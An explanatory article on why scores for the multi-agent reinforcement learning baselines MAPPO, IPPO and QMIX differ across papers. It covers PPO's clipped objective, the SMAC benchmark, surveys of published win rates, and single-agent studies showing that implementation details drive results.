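# Why baseline algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning perform differently across papers

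## What are MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, and what is a baseline for?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that receives observations and numerical rewards and chooses actions. It learns by adjusting its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In cooperative MARL, all the agents work towards the same goal, as warehouse robots or soldiers in a video-game army might.

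MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX are three algorithms for training such a team. Researchers who propose a new algorithm often run one or more of the three beside it as baselines, and report how much better the new one does. The scores reported for these baselines vary a great deal from paper to paper, even on tasks that look the same. This can happen because the definition of each algorithm covers less than one might expect.

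### The cooperative task

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives only a local observation $o_i$, not $s$ itself, and picks an action $a_i$ based on what it has observed and done so far. The actions of all $n$ agents form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and gives every agent the same reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$. The team aims to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. In a battle, the state lists every unit on the map, an observation covers only the units near one soldier, and the reward might be the damage the whole team has done.

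A single controller could choose every agent's action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with ten actions each have a hundred million joint actions. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that this approach had problems even with two agents. They described a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the other learns to do nothing because its exploration lowers the team's reward.

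The opposite approach lets every agent learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. The environment then appears to shift under each learner. Suppose a soldier has learned that charging pays, because a teammate gives covering fire. After the next round of training the teammate behaves differently and the covering fire stops. The soldier gets the same observation, charges again and loses, although the rules of the game are what they were. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put the problem as an inequality, which in the notation used here reads

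$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \neq P(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_n')$$

where $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s policy (its rule for choosing actions) before an update and $\pi_j'$ the policy afterwards. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It removes the convergence guarantees of ordinary Q-learning, and it makes stored experience misleading, since that experience records how the teammates used to behave.

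A learner that takes every agent's actions into account avoids this difficulty, because $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ does not depend on the agents' policies. This is one reason for a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the full state and every agent's observations are available. The learning algorithm may use all of this information, but the trained policies must choose their actions from local information alone.

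### PPO, step by step

IPPO and MAPPO both apply proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to multiple agents. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a single-agent algorithm. The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

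The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better than expected an action is. $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its average return from $s$ if the first action is $a$. The exact $V$ is unknown, so a second network, called the value network or critic, learns to predict it.

To turn these predictions into an advantage, PPO implementations generally use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and named. The building block is a one-step surprise:

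$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the amount by which the reward, plus the predicted value of the next state, exceeds the earlier prediction. GAE adds up the surprises from time $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise but includes the value network's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the agent's actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate avoids the bias from those errors but is much noisier, because it includes every random event up to the end of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise ten steps later still has a weight of about 0.54. In practice the sum stops at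 the end of the collected stretch of experience.

The remaining problem is how far to move the policy. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and then makes several passes of gradient steps over that batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. The policy ratio measures the drift for each action taken. If the action at time $t$ had probability $p_t^{\text{old}}$ when the agent chose it, and the updated policy gives it probability $p_t(\theta)$ in the same state, the ratio is

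$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change. Simply maximising $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ would drive the ratio far from 1 on the evidence of a single batch. PPO maximises a clipped version instead, averaged over the batch:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t \Big( \min\big( \rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t \big) \Big)$$

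The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ by the nearer end of the range.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and gradient steps have raised an action's probability from 0.25 under the old policy to 0.35, so the ratio is 1.4. If the action's estimated advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and raising the probability beyond 0.30 doesn't increase it. If the advantage were −2, the terms would be −2.8 and −2.4. The minimum would be the unclipped −2.8, so the gradient would still lower the probability. Clipping therefore removes the gradient for a large change in probability only when the change is in the direction that improves the objective.

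In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers) on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because training on one task ended up worse than random. With clipping, it was 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 0.70 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. So the value of $\epsilon$ matters too, and the definition of PPO still does not fix it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula and describes $\epsilon$ as a hyperparameter, a number that the researcher sets before training.

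PPO involves many other choices. When the policy and value networks share parameters, the objective also includes the value network's squared error, and researchers often add a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. Each extra term has its own coefficient. Researchers must also choose $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the number of passes over each batch, the batch size, the optimiser and the shape of the networks. Two PPO implementations can differ in all of these choices.

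### IPPO and MAPPO

Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) both give each agent a PPO policy that acts on local observations, and both use the shared team reward. They differ in the input to the value network. In IPPO, the value network receives only the agent's own observation, $V(o_i)$. In MAPPO, it receives global information, which in the simplest case is the state, $V(s)$. The value network is used only during training, so MAPPO's agents still act on local information alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two algorithms this way.

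The argument for global input is that a network that receives the whole situation can predict returns more easily, and better predictions give less noisy advantages. However, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that the full state is larger and may include much that is irrelevant to the task, which can slow learning. "Global information" can also reasonably mean several things, and the choice among them affects results. In the football experiments of Yu and colleagues, each agent's local observation already describes the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm there.

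Although the "I" in IPPO stands for "independent", the agents in both of these papers normally use parameter sharing, meaning the whole team has one policy network and one value network instead of a pair for each agent. Each agent feeds its own observation into the shared policy network, so agents in different situations still act differently, and all the agents' experience trains the same parameters. If the agents need distinct roles, the researcher can append an identifier to each observation, as Sunehag and colleagues did. Yu and colleagues shared parameters wherever the agents had identical observation and action spaces, which was the case in all but one of their tasks.

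### QMIX

QMIX belongs to a different family of algorithms, based on Q-learning. A Q-learner learns the value of each action and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest value, so it needs no separate policy network. It also keeps past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes.

For a team, the simplest version is independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns its own action values and suffers the full effect of non-stationarity. Learning one value for the joint action avoids that, but then finding the best joint action means searching an exponentially large set. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, found a way between the two. Each agent has a network that computes individual action values $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the agent's own history of observations and actions.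 A mixing network then combines the values of the chosen actions into one team value, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, subject to a monotonicity condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ cannot fall when an agent's individual value rises, so if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action also maximises $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The agents can therefore act separately, without the mixing network.

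QMIX enforces this condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate networks called hypernetworks compute these weights from the global state and take their absolute values. This lets the combination of individual values depend on the state in any way, while the team value stays monotonic in each of them.

Training minimises the squared difference between $Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}, s; \theta)$ and the target

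$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}', s'; \theta^-)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ collects the histories of all the agents, primes mark the next time step, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters that the program refreshes at intervals so that the target holds still for a while. Because of monotonicity, the maximum takes only one small search per agent.

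Value-decomposition networks (VDN), an earlier method by Sunehag and colleagues, set the team value equal to the sum of the individual values. A small game shows what the mixing network adds. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. No sum of individual values fits these rewards, because the rewards for the two matching outcomes would have to add up to the same total as those for the two mixed outcomes, and the totals are 8 and 2. Rashid and colleagues let the first agent choose between this game and one that always gives a reward of 7. Agents trained with VDN earned 7, while agents trained with QMIX earned 8.

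If the 0 in the table becomes a 2, each agent should prefer A when its partner plays A and B when its partner plays B. QMIX cannot represent that table exactly, because its monotonic combination allows only one ordering of an agent's actions in a given state.

### SMAC and the other test environments

Much of the evidence on these algorithms comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which is based on the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. SMAC consists of small battles, called maps, without the economy and grand strategy of the full game. Each allied unit is a separate agent that can observe up to nine distance units away and shoot up to six. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. By default the agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory, but the reported score is the win rate, the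 percentage of battles in which the team destroys every enemy unit before time runs out. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 time steps to play 32 test battles, and reported the median win rate over five independent runs.

Map names abbreviate the armies, so 5m_vs_6m sets five Marines against six. The 2019 paper has 14 maps, of which these are examples:

| Map | Allied units | Enemy units | Class |
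|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | Easy |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Super-Hard |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super-Hard |

Some maps require a specific tactic. On 3s_vs_5z, the allied Stalkers must alternate between retreating and shooting so that the enemy Zealots never catch them. On corridor, the allied Zealots must block a narrow passage before the enemy Zerglings surround them.

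The difficulty classes are based on how algorithms performed in 2019 rather than on the maps themselves. At that time, QMIX won more than 95% of battles on all five Easy maps. It made real progress on two of the five Super-Hard maps, while the other algorithms made real progress on none of them. Later papers sometimes use different labels. For example, *QSIM* (2026) lists 3s5z as Hard. The benchmark's successors include *SMACv2* (2022), which randomises unit types and starting positions, and SMAC-Hard, which varies the enemy's scripted strategy. *MARPO* (2025) reports results on both SMAC and SMAC-Hard and still includes QMIX among its baselines.

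Samvelyan and colleagues released the maps with a code library, PyMARL, which includes QMIX and VDN. Even in their own work, the networks' training frequency changed from once every eight episodes in a beta release of SMAC to once every episode in the published version.

Three other environments recur in this literature. The multi-agent particle environments (MPE), which Lowe and colleagues used, are simple two-dimensional worlds in which agents move among landmarks and, in some tasks, send each other messages. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 3D football simulator of the same name, with full matches and shorter drills such as scoring against a keeper. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players in which no one sees their own cards.

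### The baseline as an experimental control

A 90% win rate is hard to interpret by itself, because the map may be easy. Rashid and colleagues included in their StarCraft tests a scripted team that learned nothing and attacked the nearest enemy until that enemy died. The script won nearly every battle on the map with eight Marines a side, so a high win rate there was not evidence of sophisticated learning.

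A baseline serves the purpose of the control group in a medical trial. The researcher runs an existing algorithm under the same conditions as the new one and attributes the difference in scores to the new idea. For a finer control, researchers remove one component of their own method and run the rest, which they call an ablation. Rashid and colleagues did this by cutting off the mixing network's access to the state, for example. (Policy-gradient papers also use "baseline" for a value estimate that they subtract from the return, which is an unrelated meaning.)

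A gain over the baseline can be attributed to the new idea only if the baseline performs about as well as it can under the same conditions. Suppose a new method wins 90% of battles and the baseline wins 60%, but the baseline would have won 85% with better settings. Only 5 points of the 30-point gain come from the new idea. The other 25 come from the baseline's poor settings, and readers can't tell this from the published table.

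Something close to this happened with IPPO and MAPPO themselves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their IPPO with MAPPO scores from a paper that appeared at about the same time. Two years later Yu and colleagues ran both algorithms with their own code. The median win rates, in per cent, were:

| Source | Algorithm | corridor | 6h_vs_8z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO | 80 | 60 |
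| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO | 0 | 8.95 |
| Yu and colleagues | IPPO | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | MAPPO | 98.4 to 100 | 85.9 to 88.3 |

The ranges for MAPPO cover two versions of its global input. In the 2020 comparison, IPPO leads by 80 points on corridor and about 51 on 6h_vs_8z. In the 2022 comparison, the lead is gone, and the small differences that remain on 6h_vs_8z are well within the spread between seeds. IPPO also improved, and the papers differ in other ways besides their treatment of MAPPO, so one cannot attribute all of the change to a single cause. But the MAPPO that scored 0 on corridor in the earlier table was clearly weaker than the later one, which can win almost every battle there.

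The weak baseline affected the explanation as well as the ranking. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had also built their own version of MAPPO, with a global value network, and it too did substantially worse than IPPO on several hard maps. They reasonably took the agreement between the two sets of results as a sign that their implementation was correct, and concluded that the best available performance on some hard maps needed no global information. The later scores suggest that both versions of MAPPO performed well below what the algorithm could achieve.

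## How far apart are the published results for the same algorithm?

The MAPPO score of 0 on corridor might have been a rare accident. Finding out how common such gaps are requires comparing one algorithm's scores across many papers. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) did this for 75 papers and found that QMIX's published win rates on a single map could differ by about 50 percentage points.

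### Two surveys of published scores

Gorsane and colleagues searched a preprint archive for phrases such as "MARL evaluation", added papers from reference lists, and ended the search in April 2022. They kept only peer-reviewed papers on cooperative tasks, the oldest from 2016. From each paper they recorded by hand the algorithms, maps, game version, training length, number of runs and scores. When a paper printed only learning curves, they read the final value off the plot to within 5%, an error too small to matter for the gaps described here.

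Building the database also required deciding when two algorithms were the same. One paper's "MAPPO-shared", for example, went into the database as MAPPO because parameter sharing is the norm in cooperative work. This is reasonable, but it means that each name in the database covers several implementations. Anyone who compares published tables by algorithm name also treats different implementations as the same algorithm.

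QMIX was a natural choice for comparison because it appeared in 35 of the 75 papers, while MAPPO appeared in 10. Its scores on several SMAC maps differed widely between papers. Gorsane and colleagues looked most closely at MMM2, a Super-Hard map on which ten allied units, including one healing aircraft, face a larger army of the same unit types. They plotted QMIX's win rates on this map from twelve papers published between 2019 and 2021, which ranged from roughly 40% to roughly 90%.

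The twelve teams trained for anywhere from 2 million to 60 million time steps. They also used different versions of StarCraft II, and some did not name the version. These two factors explained part of the spread. Gorsane and colleagues then compared papers that matched on both factors and on every implementation and evaluation detail the papers mentioned, but the scores still differed. They concluded that unreported implementation details, or differences in how the teams measured the win rate, accounted for some of the variation. Chance may also have contributed, because most teams that used SMAC trained only about five runs.

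They also compared every paper's QMIX curve at 2 million steps on four maps. Even at this common training length, the discrepancies were larger than those associated with the game version. A likely reason is that many runs are only halfway up the learning curve at 2 million steps, where a run that learns slightly faster has a much higher win rate. For example, in Yu and colleagues' runs on MMM2, one version of MAPPO had a median win rate of 51.6% at an earlier cut-off, with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. By the end of training, the median was 90.6% and the standard deviation 2.8 points.

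*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the database with 29 papers from April to December 2022, selected by the same standards, and compared the new spread of QMIX scores with the old one. The spread had shrunk noticeably only on easy maps such as 8m, where eight Marines fight eight others.

This is weak evidence of better practice. Even the scripted team of Rashid and colleagues, which learned nothing, won nearly every battle with eight Marines a side. Almost any working version of QMIX will score close to 100% there, so the scores can't be far apart. On harder maps, the results still disagreed. That disagreement is more telling than it looks, because the new sample was much smaller and a small sample tends to have a narrower range by chance alone.

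### MAPPO and IPPO across papers

Both surveys traced results for QMIX. For the two PPO algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, the papers in the previous section can be compared with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021). In it, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues trained nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, with five seeds for each combination. They wrote EPyMARL, which extends the PyMARL library with five policy-gradient algorithms, including IPPO and MAPPO. On SMAC they trained QMIX for 4 million time steps and the PPO algorithms for 40 million, because PPO has no replay buffer. The experiments took 138,916 CPU hours, excluding the hyperparameter search.

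Even within this study, the ranking depended on the environment. QMIX came close to the best return on MMM2 but learned almost nothing in a simulated warehouse, where robots receive a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. On one warehouse task with four robots, QMIX's highest average return was 0.30, compared with 49.42 for MAPPO.

The table below compares these results with others on three Super-Hard maps, using win rates in per cent. The first row comes from an anonymous 2020 benchmark paper, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted without giving its code or number of seeds. The ranges for Yu and colleagues cover their two versions of MAPPO's global input.

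| Source | Algorithm | Code | Steps (millions) | Seeds | MMM2 | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous benchmark | MAPPO | not quoted | 10 | not quoted | not quoted | 80 | 0 |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO | own | 10 | unreported | curve only | 90 | 80 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | IPPO | EPyMARL | 40 | 5 | 15 | not tested | 82 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | MAPPO | EPyMARL | 40 | 5 | 73 | not tested | 68 |
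| Yu and colleagues | IPPO | own | up to 10 | 6 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | MAPPO | own | up to 10 | 6 | 87.5 to 90.6 | 63.3 to 84.4 | 98.4 to 100 |

Published scores for MAPPO on corridor range from 0 to 100, the widest gap possible. The sources agree much more closely on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so a reader who checked only that map would see little sign of the problem.

The largest gap for IPPO is on MMM2, where the two scores are about 72 points apart. Shorter training can't explain the lower score, because the runs that produced it trained at least four times as long as the others.

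The two teams also summarised their runs differently. Papoudakis and colleagues tested each algorithm 41 times during training, averaged each test over the five seeds, and reported the highest average. Yu and colleagues took the median of the last ten tests for each seed, then the median over the six seeds. Reporting the highest average raises Papoudakis and colleagues' scores, but using a mean instead of a median lowers them when a run fails completely. If four runs win 98% of battles and the fifth wins none, the median is 98% and the mean is about 78%.

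This could explain much of the disagreement about MAPPO on corridor. Papoudakis and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval there of 34 points either side of the mean, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others did not. But it can't explain the IPPO scores on MMM2. If the five runs by Papoudakis and colleagues had matched the median of 86.7% that Yu and colleagues found, at least three would have scored that or higher, and the mean would have been at least 52%. The mean was 15%, so most of those runs played much worse.

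Tuning may have contributed. Papoudakis and colleagues chose their SMAC hyperparameters on one map, 3s5z, and kept them for the other four. But even on 3s5z, their IPPO had a win rate of 17%, compared with the 96.9% Yu and colleagues obtained, so settings that transferred poorly between maps can't fully explain the difference.

Recent work is hard to add to such a table. *MARPO*, from December 2025, makes its main SMAC-family comparison on SMAC-Hard and uses the original SMAC only for supplementary experiments. It reports the average win rate over the last 2 million training steps. A baseline score from that comparison would differ from those above in both the enemy the agents face and how the score is calculated.

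When Samvelyan and colleagues released the SMAC benchmark in 2019, they recommended standard metrics for reporting results. They tested every 10,000 steps, but of the 37 papers in the first survey that used SMAC, at most four reported doing the same.

### Rankings that reverse

If a change of codebase raised or lowered every algorithm's score by the same amount, the rankings would survive. Often they do not.

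*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) points out that two newer algorithms, QPLEX and DOP, beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in a third paper. QPLEX is a variant of QMIX that applies the monotonicity condition to advantages instead of action values. DOP is a policy-gradient method that borrows QMIX's way of decomposing the team value.

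We would expect this pattern if researchers configured their own method more carefully than the baseline, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that they did. Hu and colleagues inspected the code of several QMIX variants and found that implementation details strongly affected performance. When they gave the algorithms the same details and the same kind of hyperparameter search, QMIX outperformed the variants.

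The comparison between IPPO and QMIX has also changed, and papers describe even the earlier result differently. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported in 2020 that, of the 16 maps they tested, IPPO beat QMIX on three hard maps and two easy ones and was competitive on a few more. Yu and colleagues later described the same IPPO results as "overall worse than QMix". Both descriptions can be true, since an algorithm can do better on some hard maps and still do worse on most of the others.

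IPPO no longer trailed QMIX in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Its median win rate was higher on 19 of 23 maps, equal on two, and lower on two by less than 2.5 percentage points. Many of the 19 leads were only a few points, so the two algorithms roughly matched on most maps. On 6h_vs_8z, however, IPPO won 84.4% of battles and QMIX won 9.4%.

The benchmark of Papoudakis and colleagues gives another ordering. The following win rates, in per cent, are from the two studies:

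| Map | IPPO, Papoudakis and colleagues | QMIX, Papoudakis and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 17 | 94 | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| MMM2 | 15 | 89 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| corridor | 82 | 53 | 98.4 | 84.4 |

On 3s5z, QMIX leads IPPO by 77 points in one study and trails it by almost 9 in the other. On MMM2, QMIX's lead shrinks from 74 points to less than one. QMIX scored about the same in both studies on these two maps, so nearly all of the change comes from IPPO's scores. On corridor, IPPO leads in both studies, and both algorithms scored higher in the later one.

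Whether a new algorithm looks like an improvement can depend on which paper the baseline score comes from. For example, an algorithm that wins 80% of battles on MMM2 would be 65 percentage points above the IPPO score reported by Papoudakis and colleagues, but almost 7 points below the one reported by Yu and colleagues.

### Why the tables don't identify the cause

The cause of a large, real gap between two papers' results can be impossible to identify because the papers differ in many ways at once. If two implementations differ in ten yes-or-no choices, there are 1,024 combinations, and the published scores cover only two. One choice may cause the whole gap, several may each contribute a little, or two may lower the score only in combination. If the papers leave out details, readers can't list all the differences.

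Isolating a cause requires changing one thing while keeping the rest fixed, usually within a single codebase. Papoudakis and colleagues came close when they trained every algorithm both with and without parameter sharing. For MAPPO on SMAC, the only other difference in their listed settings was that they standardised rewards (rescaled them to a common scale) in the runs without sharing. MAPPO won 73% of battles on MMM2 and 68% on corridor with sharing, compared with 0% and 1% without it.

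Together, these two changes shifted MAPPO's score by about as much as the gaps between papers, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also shared parameters, so the gaps in the table of PPO scores must come from differences other than parameter sharing.

*MARLlib* (2022), a library of MARL algorithms, compared SMAC results from its own newly written code with those published for EPyMARL, keeping the important hyperparameters the same. MARLlib's versions did better in 25% of the comparisons and slightly worse in 12%, and the two roughly agreed in the remaining 63%. Separately written programs can therefore give similar results when their settings match. The differences in the other 37% may be due to chance or to choices in the code that nobody had counted as important.

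## What has single-agent reinforcement learning shown about implementation details?

Single-agent reinforcement learning researchers encountered inconsistent baseline scores earlier, and several ran controlled experiments, which provide evidence that comparisons between published tables can't. Most of these experiments used PPO or its predecessor, so they are directly relevant to IPPO and MAPPO.

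### An algorithm's definition and its code

Equations define an algorithm such as PPO, but anyone who implements it in code has to decide many details that the equations leave open. Sometimes the code also departs from the equations.

PPO's value network is an example. The 2017 PPO paper trains it to minimise the squared error $(V - V_{\text{target}})^2$. OpenAI Baselines, the code library that contains the original PPO program, uses a different formula, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out:

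$$L^V = \max\big( (V - V_{\text{target}})^2,\ (\text{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{target}})^2 \big)$$

Suppose the old prediction was 5, the target is 8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction reaches 6, the unclipped error is 4 and the clipped error is $(5.2-8)^2 = 7.84$. The maximum is 7.84 and stays there as the prediction moves closer to 8, so this sample no longer provides a gradient. With returns in the hundreds, a limit of 0.2 would greatly slow the value network's learning. The effect of this line of code therefore depends on whether the program also rescales the rewards, which the PPO paper doesn't specify either.

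*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". On this view, "PPO" names a family of algorithms, and a paper's PPO score comes from testing one member of it.

A second gap separates the formal task from the benchmark. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers define algorithms for an abstract decision process but test them on software whose settings determine what counts as a state, an action or the end of an episode. Two teams can therefore run identical algorithm code on a game with the same name but give their agents different tasks.

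### One algorithm in several codebases

The early experiments used simulated robots, including the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The score is the total reward per episode, which comes mostly from moving forward. A common baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from which PPO developed. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one at each update. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

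In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) found three published sources with best average TRPO returns on HalfCheetah of 2,889, 4,734 and 4,855. They then varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five runs per setting. On HalfCheetah, a policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat two smaller ones. Two papers that proposed new methods had run their baselines with a different network.

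Many of the same researchers then compared two codebases, rllab and OpenAI Baselines. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) report TRPO's average return in each, with what they describe as the same hyperparameters. Rllab scored higher on HalfCheetah (3,576 to 1,046), but OpenAI Baselines scored higher on Hopper (2,965 to 2,021), so no single correction factor could make scores from the two libraries comparable.

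These four numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The two rllab averages are identical to those Islam and colleagues had published for their best tuned settings, so it is doubtful that the hyperparameters matched. The amount of experience may also have differed. Both libraries ran for 500 updates, but Islam and colleagues got their best results with 25,000 steps per update, whereas Henderson and colleagues list 5,000 as their default.

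A cleaner comparison appears elsewhere in the same paper. Here Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO for two million steps with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, and included the original TRPO code. The table gives the mean return over five runs and its standard error:

| Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
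| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

OpenAI Baselines matches the original code on Hopper but scores far lower on HalfCheetah. It scores more than twice as high as rllab on Hopper and lower on HalfCheetah, although the HalfCheetah difference is within the noise. The comparison with rllab doesn't hold everything else fixed, since rllab's version estimates values with a linear function instead of a neural network.

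Matching hyperparameters doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two 64-unit layers to layers of 400 and 300 units, its return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Each update changed the policy far more, with an average KL divergence about 34 times as high. The same enlargement raised the HalfCheetah return of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, from 4,198 to 5,579. A researcher who gave both algorithms the larger network to treat them equally would have made the PPO baseline much weaker.

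### Separating PPO's clipping from its code-level additions

Codebase comparisons show that details matter but not which ones. Engstrom and colleagues approached this by listing nine additions in the standard PPO program that its paper mentions briefly or leaves out. Besides the clipped value loss, they include:

- dividing rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns
- a special scheme for the networks' initial weights
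- a learning rate that falls during training
- rescaling observations to mean zero and variance one

Engstrom and colleagues had the computing budget to fully test four details of PPO, namely value clipping, reward scaling, initial weights and a falling learning rate. They trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations of these details on two simulated robots, with five seeds each, and chose the best learning rate separately for every combination. Reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

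Engstrom and colleagues next tested how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from PPO's way of updating the policy. Comparing the usual programs directly can't show this, because only the PPO program has the additions. They therefore built two more variants: PPO-M, which uses PPO's clipped objective without the additions, and TRPO+, which uses TRPO's update with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each score below. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

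| Variant | Policy update | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | yes | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M | PPO | no | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | yes | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
| TRPO | TRPO | no | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |

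On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, standard PPO scores 501 points higher than standard TRPO. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO's lead falls to 242. When neither has them, PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO, a difference within the noise. On Humanoid, standard PPO leads standard TRPO by 220 points but trails by 224 when both have the additions.

TRPO+ may owe part of its lead over PPO on Humanoid to extra search, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best configuration of additions for TRPO+ but used the standard one for PPO. But that search can't explain why PPO-M scores below PPO on all three robots.

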